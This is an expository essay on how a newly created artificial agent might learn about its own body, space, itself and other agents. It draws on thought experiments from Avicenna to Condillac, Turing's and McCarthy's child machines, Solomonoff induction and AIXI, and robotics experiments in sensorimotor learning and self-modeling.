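# How a newly created artificial agent could acquire self-knowledge and knowledge of other agents

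## What is a newly created agent, and what would it have to find out?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives inputs and chooses outputs to serve some goal. A newly created agent has just started operating, and it has whatever its makers or its training put into it but no memory of a past. Philosophers have long asked what such an agent could find out about itself and others, and since at least the eleventh century they have imagined people who come into existence fully grown or who acquire their senses one at a time. Engineers have also faced this question since about 1950, because they have to decide how much to build into a machine before they switch it on.

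Suppose engineers build a wheeled robot with two arms, stand it in a row with four others of the same build, and start its program. The program receives numbers on several thousand input lines and can send numbers out on forty more. To act sensibly, the robot has to discover many things that people don't remember learning. It has to learn that it exists, and that it is the process doing the predicting and choosing. Its outputs affect some of its inputs but not most of them, and from this it has to learn that it has abilities and that they are limited. It has to work out which of the five similar robots it is, which a complete description of the room would not tell it. It also has to learn that the other robots and the people nearby take in information and pursue goals, and that some of the noises they make mean something. It will be better than some of them at some tasks and worse at others,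 but it can't tell how it ranks from its own results alone.

Finding these things out here means representing them and using the representation to predict and choose. Researchers can study what the robot infers without settling whether it has experiences.

### Three starting points

How hard it is for a new agent to learn about itself and other agents depends on what its program contained when it started. Researchers tend to conflate three quite different cases.

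The robot might be a blank learner, with a learning procedure and plenty of data but nothing that marks input line 812 as part of a camera or output 7 as the left elbow. It would have difficulty inferring from its signals even that there is a body, a room, or objects in the room. If it succeeded, it is still unclear why a good model of the room should include the learner that built it. And if some of the patterns in its inputs come from things with goals and a language, it would have to discover that too.

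Suppose instead that the engineers install an excellent theorem prover but leave the sensors unplugged. The agent can derive the consequences of its axioms but has no data to apply them to. The interesting questions are then whether it could learn its own program and whether it could establish that its own reasoning is correct. If it also has to deal with a second reasoner of equal power, each has to predict the other while the other is doing the same.

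The engineers might instead load the robot with most of what people have written down. Large language models, which are programs trained on enormous collections of text to predict text, come close to this. Such a system can explain how factories make robots before it has ever moved. But it has not connected that knowledge to itself, so it does not know which of the things described in those texts it is, how it came to be this way, or how good it is at anything. Questions about origins are most acute here. They resemble those raised by Bertrand Russell's suggestion that the world might have begun five minutes ago, memories included, and by Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a man that a lightning strike assembles by chance.

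The distinction between these cases matters because results from one do not carry over to another. A language model that describes itself accurately may be drawing on descriptions that people wrote, so its accuracy is not evidence that a blank learner would ever form an idea of itself.

### Imagined people without a past

The Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) described his floating man in about 1027. In the passage translated in *The Thought Experimental Method* (Adamson and Benevich, 2018), he asks the reader to imagine himself as a man who comes into being all at once, fully formed and hovering in the air or in a void. His sight is veiled, he feels no movement of the air, and his limbs are spread so that they do not touch one another. A shorter version in Avicenna's *Selections on the Floating Man* also removes sound. Avicenna has no doubt that this man would affirm that he exists,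 without affirming that he has a hand, heart or brain, or any length, width or depth. Avicenna then applies the rule that what someone affirms is distinct from what he does not affirm, and concludes that the soul is distinct from the body.

Most critics object to the rule. A man can affirm that Cicero exists without affirming that Tully does, although they are the same person. In the same way, the floating man's soul might be his brain without his knowing it. A robot could likewise track its own computation without representing the processor, and the computation would still be happening in the processor. Adamson and Benevich answer with a narrower reading, in which Avicenna holds that anyone who properly has an essence in mind can see everything that belongs to it, as someone who understands triangles can see that equal sides are not part of being a triangle. If so, a man who grasps his soul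 without grasping a body has shown that connection to a body is not part of the soul's essence. They concede that the assumption is controversial, and anyone who doubts the conclusion seems to have little reason to grant it.

For a newly created agent, the more important assumption is that the floating man would grasp his own existence. Michael Marmura objected that this begs the question. Adamson and Benevich reply that self-awareness is a premise of the argument, not its conclusion. The robot with its sensors unplugged is in the floating man's position, and although this reply defends the argument's logic, it doesn't tell an engineer by what steps, if any, the robot's program would come to represent itself.

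*Hayy ibn Yaqzan*, a novel by Ibn Tufayl, a twelfth-century physician and philosopher from Muslim Spain, follows a boy who grows up on an island with no other people. As summarized in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Ibn Tufayl on Learning and Spirituality without Prophets and Scriptures*, a doe raises him, and by the age of seven he has noticed that he is unlike the other animals, so one of his earliest pieces of self-knowledge comes from comparing himself with them. He learns to control fire and build a shelter. When the doe dies, he cuts her open, finds one chamber of the heart full of blood and another empty, and decides that whatever kept her alive had lived in the empty one and left. By twenty-eight he has worked out that events have causes, by thirty-five that the universe has a creator, and at fifty he reaches a mystical vision of God. He does all this without language, which he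 learns only as an adult, from a visitor. According to Inati (1998), in *Ibn Tufayl, Abu Bakr Muhammad (before 1110–85)*, the novel's point is that human reason can reach scientific knowledge without help from society or religion, and that this knowledge prepares the way for mystical knowledge.

The story is weak evidence because Ibn Tufayl decided what Hayy would discover, but one detail is useful. Ibn Tufayl gives two accounts of Hayy's birth. In one, a princess puts her baby out to sea in a box, and in the other, Hayy forms out of fermenting clay. The rest of the story is the same after either, so nothing that happens to Hayy on the island helps show which is true.

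Hayy starts with a full set of human faculties. The French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac tried to imagine a human being without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Étienne Bonnot de Condillac* describes his thought experiment, in which a human being begins as insentient as a statue and then acquires each sense alone, or with just one or two others. The opening notice of Condillac's *Traité des sensations* (1754) asks readers to put themselves exactly in the statue's place. Condillac begins with smell, which, according to EBSCO's *Condillac Defends Sensationalist Theory*, brings up no image of external objects and reflects only changes within the statue. A statue that smells a rose experiences the smell but has no idea of a rose. It develops desires by comparing how pleasant its past and present sensations are, and it first learns through touch that there are things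 outside it.

Condillac's statue is the closest of the three to a blank learner with unlabelled inputs, but scholars disagree about how blank he meant it to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2002 entry, John Locke rejected innate ideas and principles, and Condillac rejected innate abilities as well, so that even paying attention has to be learned from experience. *Habits of Mind A Brand New Condillac* disputes that reading of everything he wrote from the *Traité* onwards. The statue can at least feel pleasure and compare sensations, and something must make that possible.

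### The child machine and the well-designed child

In the last part of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He wanted a quicker method than programming an adult mind directly. He reckoned that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and that at this rate sixty people might take about fifty years to write a program able to pass for a human in conversation, if none of their work was wasted. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, change it and try again, in a process like evolution but faster. Proudfoot (2017) adds that the machine had to learn initiative as well as discipline.

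Turing defined reward and punishment without reference to feelings. A punishment signal makes whatever the machine did just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward signal makes it more likely. He noted that if the teacher has no other channel, each reward or punishment can give the pupil no more information than one yes-or-no answer. Picking one letter out of twenty-six takes nearly five such answers, so a pupil with no knowledge of English would need about 190 to learn a single line of forty letters. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel for instructions in some language. He also allowed for a child machine with a whole system of logical inference built in. Such a machine would record as facts that the teacher says "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true, combine the two, and start on its homework.

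Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be very largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. Such a machine could not simply ask its maker how it works.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought it was a mistake to start an artificial child as a blank notebook. *McCarthy: The Well Designed Child* (Sparks, 2001) quotes him as saying that people had been proposing artificial babies since the 1950s and that every attempt had failed, probably because the babies started from nothing but their sensations. The abstract of McCarthy's *The Well-Designed Child* (1997) argues that what a child learns depends on its innate mental structure, so designers should work out what structure would be useful and build it in. His usual example is the physical object. The world is three-dimensional, but the senses respond to surfaces. A ball stays much the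 same even when its appearance changes or it disappears behind a sofa. In his 2007 slides, also titled *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy bets that getting from a blank slate to a concept of three-dimensional objects would take a long time, and doubts that anyone had built a system that could do it.

Several other items on his list concern the agent itself and other agents. The robot child should understand actions and their effects, and it should be able to introspect, which he says children begin to do by the age of three. He says real children are ready to treat people and animals as having purposes, and they assume that they are like other children, which lets them reason from themselves to others and back. Sparks thought the list left out wanting things, which an agent as defined here does from the start because it has a goal.

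As evidence that babies are born with such structure, McCarthy cites an experiment that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke repeated in 1993 with two-month-olds. The babies watched one object go behind a screen and another come out on the far side, timed as if the first had struck the second, until they got bored. The experimenters then removed the screen and showed them either a collision or a first object that stopped short while the second moved off anyway. The babies looked longer at the second scene, as they do at surprising things, and a control group that had not seen the first part looked at both scenes equally. McCarthy concludes that babies have innate expectations about how things move. But the babies had already had two months to look around, so very fast early learning would also fit the result. *Precis of the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2011) defends the broader claim, against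 Locke, Quine and Piaget, that people are born with some concepts in addition to whatever their senses and muscles supply.

AlphaZero is probably the strongest counterexample to McCarthy's pessimism. It reached superhuman strength at chess and shogi by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. But its makers gave it the rules, which specify the pieces, the squares and the legal moves. These are the game's equivalent of the objects that McCarthy's robot child would have to infer. Turing and McCarthy also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Turing compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material and expected to revise it many times, and a few revisions might well produce something like McCarthy's list.

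### Priors, short programs and AIXI

Probability theory gives the quarrel over innate structure an exact form. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it has seen any evidence, and Bayes' rule fixes how evidence should change them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The probability of hypothesis H after evidence E is the prior probability of H, times the probability of E if H is true, divided by the overall probability of E. Suppose the robot sends a pulse down one output line and a light comes on. Either the pulse controls the light, or the light comes on half the time regardless. If the robot gives the first hypothesis a prior of 0.1, one success raises its probability to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.18. Five successes in a row raise it to 0.78, and ten to 0.99. With a prior of 0.001, the same ten successes would raise it to about 0.5. With a prior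 of zero, no number of successes would raise it.

So a learner needs a prior, and evidence alone cannot determine which one. The hypothesis that the pulse controls the light for the first ten tries and never again fits the ten successes perfectly, and so do the versions in which control ends after eleven tries, or twelve, or a million. An agent cannot give these infinitely many hypotheses the same positive probability, because the total would exceed one, so the probabilities must eventually shrink towards zero. The usual choice is to favour hypotheses that are shorter to state, and "the pulse controls the light" is shorter than any version with an exception added.

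Ray Solomonoff made this preference precise in the 1960s. In Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all the programs that a universal computer could run. Each program whose output begins with the data so far gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next bit, the method compares the total weight of the programs that continue with a 1 to that of the programs that continue with a 0. If a computable process is producing the data, even one that involves chance, the expected squared errors of these predictions have a finite sum over an endless run, and the bound on that sum is smaller for simpler processes. However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, so even this very thin prior involves a choice, although switching languages changes lengths by no more than a fixed amount. The method also can't be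 carried out, because no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually print the data and which will run forever without doing so.

If the shortest programs that reproduce a robot's camera signals do it by simulating solid objects in space, Solomonoff induction will predict as if there were such objects, even if nobody programmed them in. This doesn't settle McCarthy's bet, because his complaint was about how long such learning takes, and Solomonoff induction assumes unlimited computing time.

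AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined around 2000, adds action. At each step it outputs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the actions so far and print observations and rewards, weighted by length as before. It discards the programs that conflict with its history. It then calculates the total reward it can expect from each available action up to some future horizon, averaging over the remaining programs and assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step, and takes the action with the highest total. This is the blank learner with every practical limit removed. Nothing labels its inputs apart from the reward, and it has no innate notion of objects, bodies or other minds. Its hypotheses describe only the environment that receives its actions and produces its inputs. None of them includes AIXI itself, because they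 are all programs and AIXI is uncomputable.

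## How could it get from raw signals to a body and a world?

AIXI handles unlabelled inputs by weighing every program that could have produced them. No real processor can do that, so a robot that starts out blank needs regularities that it can look for directly and that hold for almost any body in almost any surroundings. Two have proved especially useful: sensors that sit close together tend to give similar readings, and an agent can often undo a change in what it senses by moving.

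### Which inputs belong together?

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, put a learning program in charge of a simulated robot and told it only that the robot had twenty-nine inputs and two outputs, all of them numbers. The robot was in a room six metres by four with obstacles. Twenty-four of the inputs came from a ring of distance sensors with a range of one metre, one of which was faulty and always read 0.2. Another input gave the battery voltage. The last four formed a compass, with one input each for east, north, west and south, and the input for the direction the robot most nearly faced read 1. The two outputs set the speeds of the right and left treads.

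The program began by wandering. Every second it picked a pair of output values at random and held them for ten time steps, and after five minutes it had 3,000 readings from each input. For every pair of inputs it then worked out how far apart their readings were on average:

d(i, j) = average over time of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Two distance sensors side by side usually face the same stretch of wall, so this number is small for them. The program also compared how often each input took each value. A touch sensor that is only on or off would not match a light sensor on this measure, because the light sensor also takes values in between. The program counted two inputs as similar if, on both measures, the distance between them was less than twice the distance from either one to its nearest neighbour.

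Sensors on opposite sides of the ring face different walls, so their readings don't resemble each other, and the program linked them through chains of neighbours. This put all twenty-three working distance sensors, and nothing else, in one group. The dead sensor, the battery and each of the four compass inputs were left on their own, though a person would have grouped the compass inputs together.

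To lay out a group of sensors, the program treated the average differences as distances and looked for positions that would produce them. It could always find such positions with enough dimensions, so it looked for a small number of dimensions that kept most of the fit, and settled on two. The twenty-three points formed a ring, with a gap where the dead sensor should have been. Pierce and Kuipers also tried the procedure on a robot that looked down on a picture of the Oregon coast through a five-by-five array of light sensors, and the program recovered a flat grid.

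The calculation never uses the order of the inputs, so shuffling the wires beforehand would not change the result. Distances on the map it produces are average differences between readings, not centimetres, and a ring and its mirror image fit the data equally well. The program also assumes that sensors with similar readings are close together. This is reasonable for a camera, but it would be wrong for two thermometers at opposite ends of an evenly heated room.

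### What do the outputs do?

Once the program had a layout, it could detect motion. If the lowest reading in the ring is at one sensor now and at its neighbour a moment later, something has moved relative to the robot. The program estimated this motion at every sensor from how fast the sensor's reading was changing and how much it differed from the readings around it.

The program then tried thirty-two pairs of output values, spaced to cover every ratio of right tread to left. It ran them in random order, one second at a time, in different parts of the room for twenty minutes, and averaged the drift that each pair produced. This gave thirty-two patterns, although the robot has only two basic kinds of movement. Principal component analysis, a standard method for expressing many patterns as mixtures of a few, found that most of the variation came from turning on the spot, in which the readings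 slide round the ring together (1.61). The next pattern was moving forwards (0.35). A third was nearly as strong (0.27), but none of the thirty-two pairs produced it directly, so the program kept two basic actions. To turn, it ran the treads in opposite directions at roughly equal speeds, and to advance, it ran them in the same direction.

Pierce and Kuipers had earlier applied the method to a robot whose outputs directly controlled turning and advancing, and it found the same two actions. The program therefore describes a body by the actions it can perform, regardless of the machinery that produces them.

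The next step was to find out which inputs, or combinations of inputs, the program could control. It made up new quantities, such as the smallest reading in the ring, and tested whether their rate of change followed from its actions:

rate of change of y ≈ m₁u₁ + m₂u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the amounts of turning and advancing, and m₁ and m₂ are numbers that may depend on where the robot is. If a quantity passes this test, the program can bring it to a chosen value or hold it steady. For example, if the program holds the distance to the nearest wall steady while the robot moves, the robot follows the wall. The program used behaviours like this to build a map of distinct places and the paths between them. The battery voltage fell so slowly that the program classed it as constant.

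An agent can make a first, rough distinction between what it controls and everything else by sorting its inputs by whether they respond to its outputs. In *Individual and Collective Autonomous Development*, Lippi, Mariani and colleagues (2021) make this a stage in a general scheme. The agent first tries its actions, including doing nothing, without any goal. It learns which variables follow from which actions, and it also finds changes that its actions don't explain, which reveal that something else is causing them. They ran a small test in which the devices in a two-room smart home experimented in this way. The devices built a sound causal model of each room and could then, for instance, make a room dark by closing the windows and turning off the lights.

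Pierce and Kuipers assumed a static world, in which nothing changes unless the robot's outputs change it, so their program could attribute every change to the robot's own outputs. The robot standing in a row with four others would make mistakes if it did the same. Averaging would remove many of these mistakes, because the other robots' movements are unrelated to outputs it picks at random, unless those robots react to what it does.

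The simulated sensors were also free of noise, the robot stopped immediately whenever its outputs went to zero, and the program had a good deal of statistics and control theory built in. Pierce and Kuipers describe their result as an existence proof. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, a plan for extending the work to physical robots, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues write that it solved "a very restricted version" of the problem. That seems fair, but the restricted version still includes the step that looks most mysterious from outside, working out from a list of unlabeled numbers that they come from a ring of sensors on something that can turn.

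### Counting the dimensions of space

The ring is a fact about the sensors, so the agent can't infer from it that there is a space outside, or how many dimensions that space has. Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, built on an idea of the mathematician Henri Poincaré to show how an agent could learn this from its inputs and outputs. Suppose a lamp moves a metre further away, so that its image gets smaller and dimmer. If the agent follows it for a metre, it gets its old inputs back. If the lamp turns from red to green instead, the agent can't restore them by moving. The agent can therefore discover which changes are changes of position by finding the ones it can cancel by moving, without knowing what its sensors measure.

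The documentation for a later reimplementation, the Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, sets out the procedure. The agent holds its outputs fixed and sets aside any inputs that never change when the surroundings do, because these only report the state of its own body. It then makes many small random movements while the surroundings stay still, and counts the independent ways in which the remaining inputs change. Call this number p. Next it keeps still while the surroundings change, and counts again to get e. Finally it counts while both change, and gets b. The number of dimensions of change that it can cancel is

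d = p + e − b

The formula works because small changes add like vectors. The agent's own movements produce changes that fill a space of p dimensions, and its surroundings produce changes that fill a space of e dimensions. If no change belonged to both spaces, together they would span p + e dimensions. Changes that either source could produce lie in both spaces, so p + e counts their dimensions twice and exceeds b by the number of shared dimensions. The agent could undo these shared changes by moving.

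For example, a creature with one eye and an eyelid could sit on a straight rail, with a lamp further along. The creature can slide and lower its eyelid, so p is 2. The lamp can only slide, so e is 1. The eye's input depends only on the distance to the lamp and the position of the eyelid, so b is 2. So d = p + e − b = 1, which is correct for a one-dimensional world.

In three dimensions, a rigid body can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so d should be 6. In n dimensions, d should be n(n + 1)/2, which gives 3 for two dimensions and 10 for four.

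In a follow-up paper, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues tested an improved method on a simulated rat's head. The head had two eyes with forty light-sensitive cells each, two ears, and eight whiskers. The simulation mixed these ninety signals into 300 inputs. It also mixed 300 outputs to set the sixteen parameters that controlled the position of the head, the direction of the eyes, and the opening of the pupils and eyelids. The surroundings consisted of nine small lights.

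When only the rat moved, the algorithm found 14 dimensions of change. The rat's 16 parameters yield only 14 because closing the eyelid and narrowing the pupil both let less light into that eye. When only the lights moved, it found 27, since each of the nine lights can move in three directions. When both moved, it found 35. So d = 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, which is the correct value. Most of the 27 ways the lights can move change their positions relative to one another, which no head movement could undo. The other six move all nine lights together as if they were fixed to a rigid frame, and a head movement can cancel these. When the algorithm then computed outputs to produce these six kinds of change, the head moved as a rigid whole, whereas under random outputs the eyes had also rolled and the eyelids had opened and closed.

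The result does not depend on how the body encodes its signals. Rewiring all 300 inputs would change every value, but two situations that produced identical inputs before would still do so, and the method relies only on that. An agent with completely different senses could therefore reach the same number, provided those senses were rich enough to register where things were.

However, the method counts changes that the agent can cancel, which need not be spatial. In an example from the reimplementation, a light becomes twice as bright and the agent compensates by half-closing its eyes. If the rat's nine lights could brighten and dim together, the method would presumably have found a seventh dimension. Finding six dimensions also doesn't by itself show that they are three shifts and three rotations. Showing this requires knowing how the movements combine. A step forward followed by a quarter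 turn leaves the rat somewhere different from a quarter turn followed by a step forward, whereas two steps in different directions lead to the same place in either order. The simulation with the rat's head didn't examine how movements combine, and Philipona and colleagues reported only that their first experiments on this were succeeding.

An agent in an ordinary room would have trouble meeting the method's conditions. Someone has to keep the surroundings still while the agent moves. The agent can check for stillness by holding its outputs fixed and waiting until its inputs stop changing, but it can't be sure that nothing else will move once it does. The count also requires precise measurement, because the agent has to distinguish tiny real changes from error. Philipona and colleagues admitted that their 2003 method had needed "an unrealistic level of accuracy", and the follow-up's main technical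 improvement was a more stable way to estimate the changes.

Knowing the number of dimensions also tells an agent much less than a map would. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) went further with a simulated arm that carried a retina and moved in a plane. From its outputs and inputs, the system learned the full set of arrangements the retina could be in. That set had the shape of a plane combined with a circle, and it matched the retina's real position and angle. The circle arises because a full turn brings the retina back to its starting angle.

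### Robots that model their own bodies

Laboratory robots rarely start with this little. Lippi and colleagues point out that developers can generally write a model of the body into a robot's software, so the robot doesn't have to learn one. But after damage, such as a four-legged robot losing the use of one leg, the robot has to work out again what it can still do.

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes such a machine, with four legs and eight motorised joints. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then produced fifteen candidate models, which were simulated bodies with the parts joined in different ways, and adjusted them until they tilted as the real robot had. Quite different bodies can produce the same tilt, so one movement gave little indication of which model was right. The program therefore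 searched for a movement for which the models' predicted tilts differed most, and the robot made that movement next. After sixteen movements, the program used the best model to search in simulation for a way to move forwards, which the robot then tried on the floor. When the experimenters removed part of a leg, the readings no longer matched the model. The program revised the model, and the robot found a limping gait that suited its new shape.

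The most important idea here is to choose a movement for which the candidate models predict different results. If all fifteen models predict the same tilt, making the movement can't eliminate any of them. Movements chosen because the models disagreed led to the correct arrangement of parts more often than random movements did, though not always.

The robot had a lot of help, because its program already contained the parts and their shapes, and a physics simulator that modelled gravity, floors and rigid bodies. It only had to work out how the parts fitted together, which is closer to assembling a kit without the instructions than to discovering that one has a body.

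Lipson's group has since removed much of the built-in knowledge. In *Task-agnostic self-modeling machines*, Kwiatkowski and Lipson (2019) started with a four-jointed robot arm and no list of its parts. The arm made about a thousand random movements, each recorded at a hundred points, and a neural network learned to predict where the hand would end up. After about 35 hours of training, its predictions were accurate to within about four centimetres. Guided only by the network, the arm picked up objects and dropped them into a container. It succeeded every time when it could correct its position between steps, and in 44 per cent of attempts when it couldn't. The experimenters then replaced one segment with a bent one, and the network detected the mismatch and relearned its model of the arm. But the training data gave the hand's position in three-dimensional coordinates from the beginning.

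In *Full-body visual self-modeling of robot morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) trained a network to model the shape of a whole robot arm. Five cameras recorded the arm moving for about three hours, and the network learned to predict from the joint angles whether a given point in space lay inside the arm. Its predictions were accurate to about one per cent of the space the arm could reach, which was enough to plan movements that touched a target and avoided obstacles. In *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025) needed only video from a single ordinary camera, and their arm could also detect damage and adapt to it.

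Over these two decades the group stopped telling the robot what parts its body had, and later stopped giving it depth measurements, but the robot never had to discover space in these experiments. The 2006 simulator was three-dimensional, the 2019 and 2022 networks used three coordinates, and the 2025 system was built around the geometry of how a solid object projects onto a flat image. Philipona's rat did have to discover that there were three dimensions, but the lights and its head were as simple as the theory required. Nobody seems to have combined the two lines of work in a physical robot that starts with shuffled wires and ends with a usable model of its body. I expect this is possible, since each stage has worked separately, but errors at one stage would carry into the next.

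These body models are self-models in a narrow sense, because they represent the arm but not the program that builds them. The cameras also had only one arm in view, so the robot never had to distinguish its own arm from similar ones or recognise it in a mirror.

### What could a few frames of a falling apple show?

Pierce and Kuipers's program wandered for five minutes to find its sensors, and the 2019 arm needed a thousand movements. A more intelligent agent might need far less experience. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues for this with a story about a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit per second. They stop after a month and a half, having sent about four million bits.

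People notice that the bits come in groups of thirty-two and that neighbouring groups tend to be alike, as do groups 512 places apart, though less so. They conclude that the message is a two-dimensional grid, by the same reasoning that the simulated robot used to find its ring. After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and in the other it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that evolves by fixed rules from cell to cell. Ten years later a second grid begins to arrive, and its first 128 bits show that the object theory is right.

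Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence reasoning by Bayes' rule and watching through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might consider Newton's theory more likely. He says it might even guess general relativity from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

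He accepts that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so a theory with a prior of 2 to the power of minus k needs at least about k bits in its favour to reach even odds. But if a program for general relativity took a kilobyte, it would need only about 8,000 bits, and one photograph can contain millions.

In 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, replied that those millions of bits are mostly about other things. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records little more than a toy camera does. titotal grants that the agent can decode the image and could learn a lot quickly. Two frames in which the apple turns slightly would suggest a solid, three-dimensional object, because points near the middle of the red patch move further than points near its edge, and some details vanish on one side while others appear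 on the other. A third frame would let the agent consider acceleration. After that, the amount it learns from each new frame drops quickly, and the two-thousandth adds almost nothing.

In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another, but a falling apple is poor evidence for this. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their attraction is about three trillionths of a newton, which would move each of them roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for the distance is about a tenth of this, apparently because the calculation omits a division by the apple's mass, but the correction doesn't change the conclusion.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction, the agent has to suppose that something out of view is about twenty-five orders of magnitude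 heavier than anything in the picture. Simpler explanations fit just as well, such as that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship or that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force.

The agent also could not tell from a video of a falling apple how gravity varies with distance. By Newton's law, an apple that drops one metre feels a pull about three ten-millionths stronger at the bottom than at the top, and this difference changes its position by less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre over the whole fall. The video would not contain the evidence that separated Einstein's theory from Newton's, which came from the orbit of Mercury and from starlight passing close to the sun.

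A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that this is how a human physicist would approach the problem, and that an agent closer to AIXI would compare whole programs. But such a program has to print the pixels, so its length includes much more than the laws of physics:

total length = laws + scene + camera + whatever remains unexplained

The scene includes a planet with apples on it. The description of the camera is a bridge hypothesis, which specifies how events in that world become the agent's inputs. The scene and the bridge hypothesis could each easily take more bits than the laws do. Since the prior penalises every bit equally, whether it describes the physics or the camera, it may favour a program with clumsy laws and a simple camera, such as one in which a red patch slides down a grid and speeds up at each step.

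The scene may take fewer bits to describe than this suggests. Yudkowsky imagines an agent with unlimited computing power that simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for ones that contain its observations. A program of that kind runs the universe and then specifies where and when the camera is, so it doesn't need to describe the apple separately. Picking out one cubic metre and one second from the history of the observable universe takes only about 330 bits. But this works only if the laws and starting conditions determine which planets form and which apples grow. If chance also plays a part, the program has to list the outcomes of the chance events too, and nobody knows how long that list would be.

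Much of the disagreement comes from running together two things: having a hypothesis and having evidence for it. Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every computable theory before the first frame arrives, so in one sense it is already considering general relativity, and the apple has contributed nothing. Mathematicians, too, worked out curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them. Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean more than this, namely that the frames would make the theory likely. For that they have to favour it over its rivals, and Bayes' rule shows what this requires. For any two theories A and B,

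odds of A against B after the frames = odds before × P(frames | A) / P(frames | B)

If both theories predict the same pixels, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value. Suppose that relativity, with the planet it needs, takes 500 bits more to state than a constant downward pull. Then relativity starts out less probable by a factor of 2 to the power of 500, and a thousand more frames of the same apple won't change that. It can catch up only if it also explains something the constant pull doesn't, such as why apples or light exist at all. So Yudkowsky is right that a sufficiently capable agent could think of relativity, but the frames alone would give it little reason to believe the theory, as titotal rightly argues. Titotal's post illustrates this with pictures of an apple and some grass, which turn out to be computer graphics whose code contains neither theory of gravity.

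Yudkowsky's story fits this too. Brilliant people worked for years on four million bits and narrowed the possibilities to two theories. They could then choose between the two with 128 new bits, because the theories predicted different values for those bits.

The blank learner has less to work with than the agent in either account. The bits from the stars arrived in order, which is how people found the grid, and titotal assumes that the agent can already see the picture. With unlabelled and shuffled inputs, three frames give each line only three readings, and thousands of lines from a plain patch of wall would have the same three. The agent couldn't recover the layout of the image, let alone find an apple in it. It would need longer and more varied input, which the simulated robot got by moving around.

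Being able to act also helps an agent learn physics. In the 1790s Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls by hanging a rod from a wire and shielding it from draughts, and titotal remarks that nobody performs such an experiment by accident. An agent behind a webcam has to wait for a scene for which its theories make different predictions, whereas a robot with arms can set one up, much as the four-legged machine did when it chose its next movement.

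## Why would an agent that predicts its inputs come to represent itself?

The robots in the last section modelled their bodies because engineers had programmed them to. An agent that only has to predict its inputs has no such instruction. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued that such an agent would form a representation of itself anyway, because this would save storage space.

### Naming a common cause

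Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it has sensed and done and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. It can use any regularity to do this. For example, because the sun comes up every day, the agent can save space by reusing one internal code for daylight. Schmidhuber points out that the agent itself is involved in all of its actions and inputs, so a code that stands for the agent would help it encode the whole record efficiently.

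Suppose a robot rolls along a corridor with sixteen marked positions. At each step it sends a command, forwards or backwards, and gets three readings: the distance to the end wall, the size of a door in its camera image, and the loudness of a fan. Each reading has sixteen possible values, so recording it takes four bits. After a thousand steps, the full record takes 1,000 bits for the commands and 12,000 for the readings.

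But all three readings depend on where the robot is. K will stand for the thing that moves. A table giving one reading for each of K's positions takes 64 bits, so three tables take 192. With the tables, the log can record K's position at each step instead of the three readings, which takes 4,000 bits. The log doesn't need every position either, because K moves one place in the direction of each command, except at the ends of the corridor. If that rule takes 100 bits and the starting position takes four, the whole log, including the commands, shrinks from 13,000 bits to about 1,300.

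K saves bits because the agent shares it across readings. Writing a separate rule for each reading would waste only about 200 bits with three readings, but several hundred thousand with several thousand input lines.

Schmidhuber makes this argument informally in a single paragraph, and there is a good case against it. Something that affects every entry in a log in the same way doesn't need its own entry. A weather station can record temperatures for fifty years without an entry for the station. K is worth naming because its position changes, but an agent fixed to the floor, with sensors that never wore out, might save no space by naming itself.

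The compressed log also doesn't show whose log it is. If the robot sent a copy to its neighbour, the neighbour could compress it to the same tables, rule and K, but to the neighbour K would be another robot. So what makes K a self-model must be how the first robot uses it, for instance by looking up K's position when it chooses a command. Schmidhuber suggests that an agent could be called self-aware or conscious whenever it actively uses its code for itself. But the robot could use K in this way without knowing that breaking K would interrupt its own predicting and choosing.

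### Why AIXI leaves itself out

AIXI looks like the ideal compressor, but none of its hypotheses can include AIXI itself, because AIXI is uncomputable. Some of them may well simulate a corridor with something like K in it.

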